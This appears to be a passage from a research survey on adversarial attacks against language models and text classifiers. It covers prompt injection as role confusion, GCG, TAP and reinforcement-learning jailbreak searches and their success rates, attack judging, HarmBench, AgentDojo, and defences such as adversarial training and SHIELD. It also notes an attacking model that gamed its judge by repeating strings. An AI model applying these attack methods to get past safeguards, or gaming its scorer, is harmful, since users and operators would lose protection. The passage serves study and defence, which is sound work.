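Prompt injection also occurs because language models do not firmly separate instructions from data. An application joins the developer's instructions, the user's request and any retrieved documents into one sequence, with only special markers between them. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) compares this to SQL injection, in which a database runs a command that someone typed into a form. Programmers can prevent SQL injection because SQL has a grammar that lets software mark which part is code and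 which is data, but ordinary language has no such grammar.

In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) tested whether models rely on the markers. They trained a simple classifier on a model's internal vectors, using the same passages with different markers so that it could learn only the effect of the markers. They then applied it to a conversation that included the model's own reasoning. The classifier gave the reasoning passages an average probability of 85% of being reasoning, and this did not change when the markers attributed the whole conversation to the user, because the writing style outweighed the markers.

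In 1,000 attempts to make agents leak data, attacks succeeded 2% of the time when this confusion was lowest and 70% of the time when it was highest. This is only a correlation, but another experiment supports a causal link. Ye and colleagues had a model rephrase text that imitated a trusted role, keeping the argument but removing the style, and the success rate fell from 61% to 10%.

*On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) proves that prompt injection cannot be fully prevented in models that represent instructions and data in the same way and do not enforce a separation between them. The proof shows that the shared representation prevents the model from reliably recovering where a text came from, that untrusted text can influence the computations that control the model's behaviour, and that no finite training set covers every way to phrase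 an instruction. Developers may still be able to make successful injections rare or hard to find.

*ASIDE* (2025) rotates the vectors that represent data, so the same word has one vector in an instruction and another in a document. This improved the model's separation of instructions from data even without safety training. The two kinds of text still interact in the model's later layers, so the change probably doesn't remove the problem.

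### One loop, four kinds of search

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, describe most of these attacks as a loop with four steps: propose a prompt, score the response, select the best attempts and update the search. TextFooler's search for synonyms also fits this description. For language models, the loop takes four main forms:

| Search | Access to the victim | Main cost |
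|---|---|---|
| Gradient-guided | parameters | computing power |
| Reinforcement learning | replies, and sometimes token probabilities | training an attacking model |
| Led by a language model | replies | calls to the attacking model, the judge and the victim |
| Human trial and error | replies | people's time |

The best-known gradient-guided attack is GCG ("Greedy Coordinate Gradient"), by Zou and colleagues. It searches for a suffix, a string of tokens to add to the end of a harmful request. No single reply is the correct target, so GCG instead tries to make the model more likely to begin its reply by agreeing. In each step, it uses gradients to shortlist token changes, then evaluates 512 of the resulting strings on the model. It ran for 500 steps, so a 20-token suffix took 500 × 512 = 256,000 evaluations, more than 200 times as many as TextFooler needed for an average IMDB review.

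An attacker can reuse the result, which makes the cost easier to justify. Zou and colleagues optimised one suffix on 25 harmful requests, and it then worked on 84% of 100 new requests to Llama 2 7B. But evaluating every candidate on all 25 requests would take 6.4 million evaluations. (The actual number was lower, because the attack added the requests gradually.)

In 2023, Zou and colleagues found that suffixes prepared on small open models also worked on some commercial ones. Counting an attack as successful if any of several suffixes worked, their success rate was 86.6% on GPT-3.5 and 46.9% on GPT-4, but only 2.1% on Claude 2. More recent models seem harder to attack this way. In *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026), Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr adapted GCG to prompt injection and prepared attacks on Qwen3-4B, a small open model. The attacks succeeded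 22% to 36% of the time on larger Qwen models, but less than 2% on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Gradients may not help much. When Hofer and colleagues replaced GCG's gradient-based shortlist with random tokens, the attack's success rate on two groups of tasks was about 33%, compared with about 25% for the original.

They had better results with TAP ("Tree of Attacks with Pruning"), a search led by a language model. One model writes several candidates, another scores the victim's responses from 1 to 10, and the attack develops the best candidates further. These are the results on Qwen3-4B, both for injections written for one task and for "universal" injections meant to work on many:

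| Attack | Success, one task | Time per run | Success, universal | Time per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 23.0% | 1.5 hours | 24.1% | 21.9 hours |
| TAP | 44.6% | 0.6 hours | 45.2% | 2.4 hours |

TAP was faster and about twice as successful, although the times exclude the calls to GPT-5, which wrote the injections. When the weaker GPT-5-mini wrote them instead, the success rate of universal injections fell from 45.2% to 10.7%. Because of its safety training, GPT-5-mini sometimes refused to write an injection or wrote one that included a warning not to trust it.

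Reinforcement learning also trains the attacking model on its scores. Nasr and colleagues gave the attacking model five attempts per session and showed it the victim's response and a score after each one. Training then adjusted its parameters to favour the approaches that scored well. They ran 32 sessions for each test case, starting with an attacking model that had no safety training. In principle, this method needs only the victim's replies, but several of their scores also used the probabilities the victim assigned to particular words, which many services do not reveal.

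People are still strong competitors to automated search at finding attacks. Nasr and colleagues held a contest with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes, and compared the results with those of their own model-led search. Both were tested on 29 agent scenarios, some with defended systems. At least one person succeeded in every scenario, while the search succeeded in 69%, using up to 800 queries per scenario. But the search ran only once per scenario, while the contest often had hundreds of people trying independently. Only three people attempted all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75%, and the other two did worse than the search.

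An attack's reliability also depends on whether the attacker can try again. Universal TAP injections succeeded in only 4.7% of individual trials against GPT-5. Hofer and colleagues made four injections for each case and tried each one six times. In 30% of cases, at least one of the 24 trials succeeded. This higher figure may be more relevant to an attacker who can send many emails.

### Deciding whether an attack worked

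The simplest way to judge whether an attack succeeded is to check the reply against a list of phrases. *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023) followed Zou and colleagues in counting a reply as a successful attack unless it contained a phrase such as "I'm sorry" or "illegal". This rule can count gibberish or a harmless answer to a different question as a success, and it counts a harmful answer as a refusal if the answer contains a listed phrase. Mazeika and colleagues found that changing only the maximum length of the replies could shift success rates under such rules by up to 30%.

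People can recognise these cases, but the cases still need a definition. Wei and colleagues sorted replies into refusals, on-topic answers and unclear cases, without checking whether the answers were accurate. This is a reasonable test of whether a model refuses, but a weaker measure of danger, because it counts instructions that would never work as successes.

Reading thousands of replies is expensive, so most researchers use another language model as the judge. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared such judges with human labels on 6,642 replies to harmful requests. An automatic judge had already marked all of these replies as harmful, but people agreed in only 1,437 cases, or 22%. (The paper prints the percentages for harmful and harmless replies the wrong way round.)

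Four other judges did only slightly better than chance, on average, on a balanced selection of these replies. This probably understates their accuracy in ordinary use, because the selection leaves out the many plain refusals that the original judge had recognised. But the flagged replies determine an attack's success rate.

The paper corrects a reported success rate by multiplying it by the judge's precision, the share of the successes it labels that people confirm. If the reported rate is 80% and the judge's precision is 50%, the corrected rate is 40%. The correction removes false successes but does not account for real ones that the judge missed.

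When an attack makes many attempts, a lenient judge is much more likely to report at least one false success. Suppose a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless replies as harmful, and its errors are independent. An attack that gets 100 harmless replies has a 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%, chance of at least one apparent success. Some attacks sample up to 10,000 replies per request.

The problem also grows when the judge guides the search, because the search may find prompts that the judge wrongly counts as successes. Nasr and colleagues saw their reinforcement learning attack raise its score by repeating a string many times, so they checked all their reported attacks by hand. In the TAP experiments, the judge identified every successful injection against Qwen3-4B, but only 52.3% of the successes it reported were real. Against GPT-5, its precision was 29.4%, although its accuracy was 85.9%. Most attacks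 on GPT-5 failed, so the judge could be right most of the time by predicting failure.

### HarmBench and AgentDojo

HarmBench is a shared test for jailbreaks. Mazeika and colleagues created it after finding at least nine different evaluation methods in earlier papers, which made the published success rates almost impossible to compare. It contains 510 harmful behaviours, 110 of which involve images, and fixes the length of replies at 512 tokens. They also tested possible judges on difficult cases, such as replies that begin with a refusal and then comply, or harmless paragraphs unrelated to the request. They compared 18 attacks on 33 models and defended systems. No attack or defence worked well in every case, and larger models were no more robust than smaller ones.

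HarmBench detects copied copyrighted text by comparing a model's output with stored fingerprints of the originals. For most other behaviours it uses a trained classifier, which was one of the four judges that did poorly in *A Coin Flip for Safety*. Sharing a benchmark therefore makes results easier to compare, but it doesn't ensure that every judgement is correct.

*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) avoids much of this difficulty by testing an agent's actions. It simulates an office workspace, the messaging service Slack, a travel agency and a bank. It pairs 97 user tasks, such as paying a bill, with attackers' goals, such as sending money to the wrong account, to make 629 test cases. After each run, a program checks the state of the simulation to see, for example, whether the money has moved. Debenedetti and colleagues did not use a language model as the judge, partly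 because an injection that fooled the agent might also fool the judge.

AgentDojo also measures how many tasks an agent completes with and without an attack. This matters because an agent that can't use its tools properly will look secure. In 2024, more capable models tended to be easier to attack, partly because weaker ones failed to carry out the attacker's task even after accepting the injection. This pattern no longer always holds, since GPT-5 resisted the attacks by Hofer and colleagues far better than the much smaller Qwen3-4B.

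Checking only whether an attack achieved its goal can miss failures in the user's task. *Security–Fidelity Tradeoffs* (2026) points out that a model can avoid following an injected instruction either by treating it as data or by ignoring it. If a user asks for a translation of an email that contains an instruction, the model should translate the instruction without following it. A model that omits the instruction resists the injection but produces an incomplete translation.

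## Whether the altered text keeps its meaning

A review in the MR dataset calls a film "a ho-hum affair, always watchable yet hardly memorable". BERT labelled it negative with 83.9% confidence. The TextFooler attack then replaced "hardly" with "just", and BERT labelled the new version positive with 99.8% confidence. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) includes this example among ten randomly chosen attempts. The new version passed TextFooler's similarity filters, so the attack counts as a success. But the edit removed the review's main criticism, and a reader could fairly call the result positive, in which case BERT made no error.

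The 2019 survey *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* warned that edits must not change the correct ("should-be") output, and found that few of the attacks it covered took this into account.

Searching for label changes raises the proportion of altered texts whose meaning has changed. Suppose 100 altered versions of a review pass the filters, and five of them reverse its sentiment. A good classifier will change its label on all five. If it also wrongly changes its label on five of the other 95, the search finds ten apparent successes. Half of these are invalid because their sentiment did change, compared with only 5% of the versions that passed the filters.

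Whether an edit is valid also depends on the task. Changing "kid" to "girl" doesn't affect a film review's sentiment, but Jin and colleagues point out that it matters when a model has to decide whether one sentence follows from another. "A kid with red hat is running" implies that a kid is running, but not that a girl is. Morris and colleagues also imagine a classifier that separates modern English from Shakespeare's, where changing "why" to "wherefore" would keep the meaning but change the correct label.

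### What similarity scores miss

A simple model shows why a high similarity score can hide a reversal. Suppose a program represents a text by adding up its words' vectors, and that these vectors have equal length and are all at right angles to one another. If an attacker replaces one of n words, the cosine similarity between the two texts is

(n − 1)/n

With a simple encoder, replacing one word gives a similarity score of 0.95 for a 20-word review and 0.995 for a 215-word one, whichever word the attacker replaces. Real sentence encoders are more sophisticated, but they seem to share some of this weakness. Jin and colleagues found that the share of changed words accounted for 94% of the variation in similarity scores across their classification experiments. They took this as a sign that both numbers are useful measures of how much a text has changed. It also suggests that the average similarity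 score adds little information about meaning beyond the share of changed words.

Jin and colleagues add that their encoder is less sensitive to changes of meaning in texts of under 20 words. *Second-Order NLP Adversarial Examples* (2020) points out that the similarity check is itself a model that an attack can fool. An attack that appears to succeed may therefore have fooled the check instead of the victim model.

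### Asking people about TextFooler

Jin and colleagues had two native English speakers judge 100 altered MR sentences and 100 from SNLI, a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another. The judges' labels for the original and altered versions agreed 92% of the time on MR and 85% on SNLI. The judges also rated each altered text as "similar" (1), "ambiguous" (0.5) or "dissimilar" (0) to the original, and the ratings averaged 0.91 on MR and 0.86 on SNLI. On MR, the average grammar score fell from 4.22 to 4.01 out of 5.

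Morris and colleagues got a much less favourable result when they asked people whether the changes preserved the original meaning. They avoided asking whether the texts were "similar" because, they argue, people tend to call two sentences similar if they share most of their words, even if the meanings differ. Ten people rated each text from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 5 ("strongly agree"). TextFooler averaged 3.28 and the genetic attack of Alzantot and colleagues averaged 2.70, both well below 4 ("agree").

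Grammar-checking software found more errors in the altered version than in the original for 50% of TextFooler's texts and 32% of the genetic attack's. Some were errors that people rarely make, such as "a grates, lanky flick". When judges had to say whether MR sentences were real or computer-altered, they labeled 57% of TextFooler's texts and 19% of the originals as altered.

### Stricter limits

Morris and colleagues then adjusted TextFooler's filters to match people's judgements. They showed people pairs of words and asked whether replacing one with the other would generally preserve a sentence's meaning. From the answers, they raised the minimum similarity between words to 0.9. (Jin and colleagues give the original minimum as 0.7, Morris and colleagues as 0.5.) They also generated texts with minimum sentence similarities from 0.95 to 0.99, measured with a BERT-based encoder, and had people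 rate 100 texts at each level. At 0.98, the average judge agreed that the meaning was the same. They also added a grammar check.

The success rate against BERT fell by 71 to 88 percentage points:

| Dataset | Success, original limits | Success, stricter limits | Meaning rating, original limits | Meaning rating, stricter limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 85.0% | 13.9% | 3.41 | 4.06 |
| Yelp | 93.2% | 5.3% | 3.05 | 3.94 |
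| MR | 86.6% | 10.6% | 3.37 | 4.18 |
| SNLI | 94.5% | 7.2% | not rated | not rated |
| MNLI | 95.1% | 14.8% | not rated | not rated |

Strict limits also reject good edits, so the share of TextFooler's MR successes that were valid may be higher than about one in eight. In one review, TextFooler changed "a passable date film" to "a presentable date film", which keeps the sentiment, but the stricter attack failed on that review. The judges also rated whether edits preserved the whole meaning, which is a higher standard than preserving the label.

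The word limit reduced the attack's success the most. When Morris and colleagues removed only this limit, the success rate rose to 52.9% on MR and 87.1% on IMDB. Removing only the sentence limit raised it to 28.7% and 45.0%, and removing only the grammar check made little difference. So on long reviews, requiring a sentence similarity of 0.98 barely restrains an attack that has no word limit, as the simple model above predicts.

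### Nine attacks compared

*How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2023) is the largest of these human studies. In it, 378 people judged more than 3,000 texts, some original and some altered by one of nine word-level attacks on sentiment classifiers. Participants saw altered and unaltered texts mixed together, labelled each one positive or negative, and said whether they thought a computer had altered it. Later they compared altered texts with the originals and rated how well the meaning had survived, from 1 to 4.

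| Attack | Readers gave the original label | Readers suspected alteration | Meaning preserved (1–4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BAE | 55.4% | 50.6% | 1.70 |
| CLARE | 55.4% | 55.9% | 1.70 |
| Particle swarm | 63.5% | 68.5% | 1.99 |
| BERT-Attack | 71.1% | 63.9% | 2.07 |
| PWWS | 74.8% | 65.5% | 2.09 |
| FGA (genetic) | 84.2% | 46.5% | 2.67 |
| TextFooler | 85.9% | 61.5% | 2.47 |
| Kuleshov (greedy) | 86.8% | 63.9% | 2.09 |
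| IGA (genetic) | 87.5% | 59.1% | 2.58 |
| All altered texts | 71.9% | 60.3% | 2.11 |
| Unaltered texts | 88.8% | 21.4% | – |

Readers gave 28.1% of the altered texts a different label from the original. BAE and CLARE did worst, with results close to chance. Both choose replacement words with a masked language model, which can suggest words with the opposite meaning. Readers found BAE's texts less suspicious than most, so an altered text can sound natural even when it has lost its original meaning.

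Readers gave TextFooler's texts the original label almost as often as they gave unaltered texts the correct one. This is a better result than the ratings by Morris and colleagues might suggest, but the two studies are compatible because a review can lose much of its meaning and still be recognisably positive. In both studies, readers flagged about 60% of TextFooler's texts and about 20% of the originals as suspicious.

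Changing more words had no measurable effect on whether readers kept the original label, but it made them more suspicious. Dyrmishi and colleagues chose texts evenly across levels of alteration, up to 40% of the words for most attacks. Their sample may therefore include a larger share of heavily altered texts than the attacks would normally produce, which would raise the suspicion figures.

They also conclude that grammar errors do not make readers suspicious, but they may have misread the answers. The questionnaire asked whether the text followed grammar rules, so "yes" meant that it had no errors, but the analysis seems to count "yes" as reporting an error. That would explain why BERT-Attack appears to have the fewest errors when readers see its texts alone and the most when they see them beside the originals, while CLARE shows the reverse.

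Some edits stand out regardless of grammar. In *Some Odd Adversarial Perturbations and the Notion of Adversarial Closeness*, Tonni, Faustini and Dras (2025) describe a customer review in which TextFooler changed "the us and china" to "the us and porcelain". They had people rate altered reviews against the originals from 1 ("very close") to 5 ("very different"). The average rating was 2.82, or 3.12 when the attack had changed a name.

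### Short texts and the need for a baseline

Guo and colleagues ran two such checks on LBA, the label-only attack designed for small query budgets. They had GPT-4o label the texts that LBA altered to attack BERT with its smallest budget. They also had ten volunteers label 50 altered texts each from MR and IMDB, produced with a somewhat larger budget.

| Dataset | Words per text | GPT-4o, unaltered texts | GPT-4o, LBA's texts | Volunteers, LBA's texts |
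|---|---|---|---|---|
| MR | 20 | 91.5% | 66.2% | 70.4% |
| AG News | 43 | 89.4% | 87.4% | not tested |
| Yelp | 152 | 98.4% | 94.7% | not tested |
| IMDB | 215 | 93.3% | 91.9% | 90.6% |

Validity is mainly a problem on MR. A 20-word review often expresses its opinion in one or two words, and an attack has to change those words. In a long review, other sentences repeat the opinion, so readers can still recover it after several bad substitutions. The share of words that indicate the label matters too. AG News items are also fairly short, and LBA changed about 14% of the words in both MR and AG News, but most words in a news item give some clue to its topic.

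GPT-4o's labels are an imperfect check, because a text that fools BERT may fool GPT-4o too. The volunteers' similar result on MR suggests that many of the labels really had changed. But Guo and colleagues report no volunteer labels for the unaltered texts, so it is unclear how much of the remaining 29.6% is ordinary disagreement about film reviews.

A baseline makes it possible to estimate this. Suppose there are two labels, judges mislabel a share e of all texts, and an invalid edit always reverses the correct label. If a share v of the altered texts is valid, judges will give the original label to a share

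m = v(1 − e) + (1 − v)e

The first term covers valid texts that the judges label correctly, and the second covers invalid texts that they label incorrectly. Solving for v gives

v = (m − e)/(1 − 2e)

For LBA on MR, GPT-4o's results give m = 0.662 and e = 0.085, so v is about 70%. In the study by Dyrmishi and colleagues, v is about 78% across all nine attacks, 96% for TextFooler and 57% for BAE. These estimates are rough because judges probably make more mistakes on garbled texts. The best baseline would be the unaltered versions of the same texts, since attacks may succeed more often on reviews that were already ambiguous.

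Texts with fewer changed words did not keep their meaning much better. On MR, TextHoaxer changed about one and a half times as many words as LBA, but GPT-4o gave the original label to 66.1% of TextHoaxer's texts and 66.2% of LBA's. LBA's texts were slightly easier to follow, although GPT-4o rated only 38% of them fully understandable.

### Whether attackers need to be subtle

Chen, Gao and colleagues (2022) argue in *Why Should Adversarial Perturbations be Imperceptible?* that real attackers often don't care whether their text looks odd. Someone posting abuse wants to get past the filter and still have the target understand the insult. In one offensive message, the PWWS attack replaced "toaster" with "wassailer" and lost most of the meaning. A real attacker might instead put a space inside the swear word and add "peace peace peace" at the end, which looks strange but leaves the insult intact.

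Chen and colleagues therefore rank fooling the filter, preserving the harmful content and using few queries above small changes and fluent writing. They built a simple attack, ROCKET, from rules such as inserting spaces, swapping letters and adding distracting words. On a hate speech dataset, it succeeded 72.4% of the time with about 19 queries, while TextFooler succeeded 10.4% of the time with 78. But DeepWordBug, with a generous edit allowance, reached 85.4% with 22 queries, so attackers could already get such results with existing methods. On one spam dataset, no attack succeeded more than 2.2% of the time.

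Eger and Benz (2020), in *From Hero to Zéroe*, consider character changes more realistic on social media than paraphrases, but whether the altered text keeps its meaning still needs checking. According to *Perturbations in the Wild*, character-level attacks such as TextBugger and DeepWordBug are generally built on the untested assumption that readers will understand the altered text.

The argument holds when the reader will accept a text that has obviously been altered. For example, an insult with a typo in it still hurts. Morris and colleagues give the example of illegally shared PDFs, whose readers know that someone has modified the file and don't mind. The argument also holds when an employee smuggles confidential information out to an accomplice.

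Awkward wording can ruin an attack that depends on the reader's trust, as in phishing, fake reviews and disinformation. *The Limits of Adversarial Text Attacks*, a blog post, compares versions of a lottery scam. "You have win the lottery" might pass a filter, but most people would hesitate to click the link. Some spam can tolerate odd spelling, since someone looking for cheap pills may accept "p1lls", though the target of a bank scam probably won't. Chen and colleagues accept that spam and fake news work better when they read naturally, and say only that fluency should give way when it conflicts with the main goals.

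Both sides accept the need for validity. Even so, *Q-FAKER* (2025), which tests its attack on the security datasets that Chen and colleagues collected, measures text quality by sentence similarity, perplexity and added grammar errors, none of which shows whether an altered spam message is still spam.

### Counting success and preservation together

An attack's success rate and its similarity score can move in opposite directions, so some researchers combine them. Przybyła, Shvets and Saggion (2023), in *Verifying the Robustness of Automatic Credibility Assessment*, introduced BODEGA, a benchmark with four tasks: detecting propaganda, rumours and highly partisan news, and checking claims against evidence. They wanted to avoid a fixed limit on changes, because no single limit suits both a sentence and a whole news article. For each text, the score is

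BODEGA score = confusion × semantic similarity × character similarity

Confusion is 1 if the classifier changes its label and 0 if it doesn't. *Attacking Misinformation Detection Using Adversarial Examples Generated by Language Models* (2024) explains that semantic similarity comes from BLEURT, a trained model that compares the meanings of two texts, and that character similarity is based on edit distance. Both run from 0 to 1. The three values are multiplied, so a successful attack with a semantic similarity of 0.8 and a character similarity of 0.9 scores 0.72, and a failed one scores 0.

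This score penalises an attack that succeeds by rewriting everything, but very different attacks can get the same score. An attack that succeeds on 90% of texts, with the product of the two similarities averaging 0.5 on those texts, scores 0.45, as does one that succeeds on 50% and averages 0.9. Character similarity also favours typos over good paraphrases, which may share few words with the original.

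A BODEGA score still doesn't measure validity. Changing "hardly" to "just" takes six edits in a review of 55 characters, so the character similarity is high, and the result depends on whether BLEURT gives the reversal a low similarity score. In one of the benchmark's propaganda examples, BERT-Attack changed "Despite the hysteria of the left" to "Given the hysteria of the left", which changes the sentence's argument, though it is still propaganda. Przybyła and colleagues consider this a good adversarial example.

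The most direct combined measure is the share of texts on which the attack fools the classifier and people still give the original label. Suppose a classifier labels 100 short reviews correctly and an attack changes its answer on 90 of them, a 90% success rate. Judges give the original label to 63 of the 90 altered reviews, or 70%, so the rate of confirmed successes is 63%. If the same judges mislabel 10% of unaltered reviews, the formula above gives v = (0.70 − 0.10)/0.80 = 75%, which raises the estimated rate of valid successes to about 68%. If the attack must also go unnoticed and readers suspect half of the valid texts, the rate falls to 34%.

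Checking texts after the attack can underestimate what an attacker could achieve. An attack that stops at its first success does not search for other versions of the same review, and some of the 22 or so invalid texts might have had valid alternatives. *DecisionRobust* partly avoids this problem by counting a success if any of several altered versions passes its checks. Morris and colleagues applied their limits during the search, so their attack could continue searching after a rejection, but it could use only very close synonyms.

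## Defences for fine-tuned classifiers

### Adversarial training

A developer who fine-tunes a classifier chooses what it learns from, so the obvious defence is to train it on adversarial examples. Ordinary training looks for parameters that make the average error on the training texts small. Adversarial training looks for parameters that keep the error small even after the most damaging allowed change:

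min over θ of E[ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(f(X + δ; θ), y) ]

Here X is a training text represented as vectors, y is its correct label, f is the classifier with parameters θ, and L measures the error. The change δ can be anything up to size ε, and E is the average over the training texts. In practice, training alternates between searching for a δ that increases the error and adjusting θ to reduce it.

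Finding the worst change to a text would mean testing every combination of substitute words, so developers use approximations. They can run an existing attack on the training texts and add the results, with the original labels, to the training data. This prepares the classifier mainly for that attack, and if a change alters a text so much that its original label no longer fits, the classifier learns from a wrong label. Alternatively, developers can use gradients to shift the word vectors in a direction that increases the classifier's error. The shifted vectors rarely match real words, but that matters less than in an attack because nobody has to read them.

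Li, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Searching for an Effective Defender*, compared both approaches on BERT and modified a vector-based method called FreeLB. Each step of FreeLB's search moves the vectors by a distance α, so t steps move them by at most tα. The original method also keeps the total movement below a small limit. Their version, FreeLB++, drops that limit and takes more steps (30 on AG News and 10 on IMDB).

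| Training | AG News, no attack | AG News, TextFooler | IMDB, no attack | IMDB, TextFooler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.5% | 19.1% | 92.1% | 10.3% |
| With adversarial texts added | 94.4% | 38.6% | 91.9% | 19.0% |
| FreeLB | 94.7% | 31.6% | 93.0% | 29.4% |
| FreeLB++ | 95.1% | 51.5% | 93.2% | 45.3% |

FreeLB++ more than doubled BERT's accuracy under attack and slightly improved its ordinary accuracy, so improving robustness does not always reduce accuracy. Taking too many steps lowered both, probably because the vectors no longer resembled the original text. The gain also depended on the attack. Against BERT-Attack on AG News, FreeLB++ reached 41.8% accuracy, slightly below the original FreeLB's 43.9%.

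A later benchmark, *Tougher Text, Smarter Models* (Wang and Lin, 2025), tested seven existing defences on six datasets, with less encouraging results. On SST-2, RoBERTa's accuracy under TextFooler was 7.8% with ordinary training and between 6.4% and 9.2% with three vector-based methods, which took 2.6 to 6.3 times as long to train. One of the three was FreeLB, but the benchmark ran it with only five search steps and did not include FreeLB++, so it doesn't contradict the earlier result.

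Training-time temperature scaling divides the classifier's raw scores by 10 during training, before converting them to confidences. It raised RoBERTa's accuracy under the TextFooler attack to 45.6% and added only about 10% to the training time.

Some of this gain may not be real. Wang and Lin warn that an extremely overconfident classifier can seem robust because its confidence barely moves when an attacker changes a word. Dividing the raw scores by 10 during training pushes the classifier to produce scores that are further apart. If the finished classifier skips the division, its confidence will be close to 100% on most texts, which hides the changes in confidence that TextFooler needs. The benchmark used only TextFooler and TextBugger, which both rely on confidence scores here, so a label-only attack would have been a useful check.

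Wang and Lin's own variant starts with a temperature of 10 and adds half the prediction's entropy, a measure of uncertainty. With two labels, entropy is at most 0.69, so the temperature never exceeds 10.35. The variant reached 48.9%, but such a small adjustment seems unlikely to explain the improvement.

### More computing power for both sides

In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) studied what happens when attackers and defenders both get more computing power. They fine-tuned classifiers with between 7.6 million and 14 billion parameters on tasks such as spam detection. Their main attack, the gradient-guided suffix search GCG, added ten tokens to each text.

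Size alone was an unreliable defence. On IMDB, the attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. But on spam, the model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to fool than the one with 124 million.

Adversarial training worked much more consistently. In each round, Howe and colleagues attacked the current classifier, added 200 new adversarial texts to a pool, and trained on a mixture of 1,000 attacked and ordinary texts. On several tasks, five rounds cut the attack success rate from over 90% to under 20%, and further rounds brought it below 5%. Accuracy on ordinary texts usually stayed the same or improved.

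The attacker still gained more from extra computation. On spam, Howe and colleagues measured how much computation an attacker needed to reach a 2% success rate. At every model size, doubling the computation used for adversarial training less than doubled that amount, so an attacker who also doubled their computation would gain the advantage. This compares rates of growth, not total computation, since a defender trains once while this kind of attacker must repeat the computation for every text.

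Increasing model size favoured the defender, and Howe and colleagues suggest that attacks could come to require more compute than defence if this trend continues well beyond the sizes they tested. The defence also has to cover the kind of change the attacker makes. Training on suffixes protected the classifiers against another suffix attack, BEAST, but no model of any size reliably resisted strings placed at the start of the text. The study did not test synonym attacks like TextFooler.

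### Cleaning and flagging the input

A developer can also try to undo an attacker's changes before the text reaches the classifier. Spelling correction is the natural choice against typos, since it turns "supreb" back into "superb". *SHIELD* (Le, Park and Lee, 2020) tested a corrector called ScRNN with BERT. Under the DeepWordBug attack, the corrector raised accuracy on hate speech from 16% to 33% but lowered it on film reviews from 20% to 11%.

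An attacker who can query the classifier and spelling corrector together can look for typos that the corrector turns into the wrong word. Spelling correction also doesn't counter attacks that substitute correctly spelled synonyms. Against TextFooler, which makes such substitutions, the ScRNN corrector lowered BERT's accuracy on film reviews from 9% to 3%.

A developer can defend a classifier against synonym swaps by giving every word in a group of synonyms the same code. If "superb" and "sumptuous" share a code, swapping them doesn't change the classifier's output. But the developer has to decide where each group ends. Small groups leave many swaps available, while large ones erase useful differences, such as that between "good" and "superb". Words with several senses are also hard to group. For example, "lead" belongs with both "star" and "leash".

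*Defending Pre-trained Language Models from Adversarial Word Substitutions Without Performance Sacrifice* (2021) replaces rare words, and some randomly selected ones, with random choices from their closest and most common synonyms. Attacks often introduce rare words, so replacing them can reverse a harmful change. The random choice also makes the result harder to predict. RMLM, which *GenFighter* (2024) uses for comparison, adds random noise to a sentence and then corrects the damaged context.

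Detection methods use similar clues to flag a text instead of repairing it. *TextShield* (2023) compares its method with the detectors FGWS, which uses word frequency, and WDR, which uses the classifier's prediction scores. Neither detector can supply the correct label, so the paper adds a corrector to both for the comparison. *Don't sweat the small stuff, classify the rest* (2022) makes several copies of a text with random synonyms and takes a vote over the classifier's predictions for them. It flags the text as adversarial if the vote differs from the classifier's label for the unchanged text.

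*Toward Stronger Textual Attack Detectors* (Colombo, Picot and colleagues, 2023) presents a benchmark for attack detectors that covers nine attacks, three datasets and two language models. It also introduces a detector, LAROUSSE, which outperformed earlier ones.

False alarms matter a great deal because most texts are not adversarial. Suppose ten out of 10,000 comments are adversarial, and a detector catches 90% of them but also flags 5% of the others. It catches nine attacks and flags about 500 ordinary comments, so fewer than 2% of its alarms are correct. A detector that looks for rare words may also flag texts that contain dialect or technical terms.

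### SHIELD

SHIELD tries to disrupt the attacker's search. TextFooler and similar attacks compare the scores of many altered versions of a text, which works best if the classifier processes all of them in the same way. Le and colleagues replaced only the last layer of a trained classifier with five small networks, or "heads". For each text, the system combines their scores:

score = (1/5) × Σ αⱼ × wⱼ × yⱼ

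Here yⱼ is the score from head j, and wⱼ is a weight that depends on the text. The factor αⱼ depends on the weights and includes random noise. Training encourages the heads to respond to different features of the text. An attacker who changes one word may therefore change both the heads' scores and the way the system combines them.

SHIELD adds about 8.3% to BERT's parameters, whereas an ordinary ensemble of five BERT models needs five times as many parameters as one. Averaged over 14 attacks, SHIELD raised BERT's accuracy from 27% to 36% on film reviews, from 41% to 51% on hate speech and from 65% to 88% on clickbait. Scores on unaltered texts hardly changed.

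The reasoning behind SHIELD has weaknesses. Weights that depend only on the text still produce a fixed classifier, which an attacker can search like any other, though perhaps less efficiently. The random part varies between queries, but an attacker can submit the same text several times and average the scores.

Liu and colleagues tested SHIELD with SEP-Attack, their transfer attack, which uses surrogate models to prepare ten candidates. They also tested a BERT model trained on adversarial examples from HotFlip, a white-box attack that uses gradients to choose substitutions. The "left" columns give estimated accuracy after the attack, calculated by multiplying the original accuracy by the share of correct answers that stayed correct.

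| BERT version | AG News, before | Attack success | Left | IMDB, before | Attack success | Left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 93.0% | 58.8% | 38% | 90.9% | 99.1% | 1% |
| HotFlip training | 91.6% | 33.3% | 61% | 89.6% | 85.4% | 13% |
| SHIELD | 88.0% | 47.1% | 47% | 88.0% | 97.9% | 2% |

HotFlip training helped considerably on short news items, but neither it nor SHIELD protected long reviews well. SHIELD also lowered accuracy on unattacked AG News items by five percentage points, a drop that Le and colleagues did not find in their tests.

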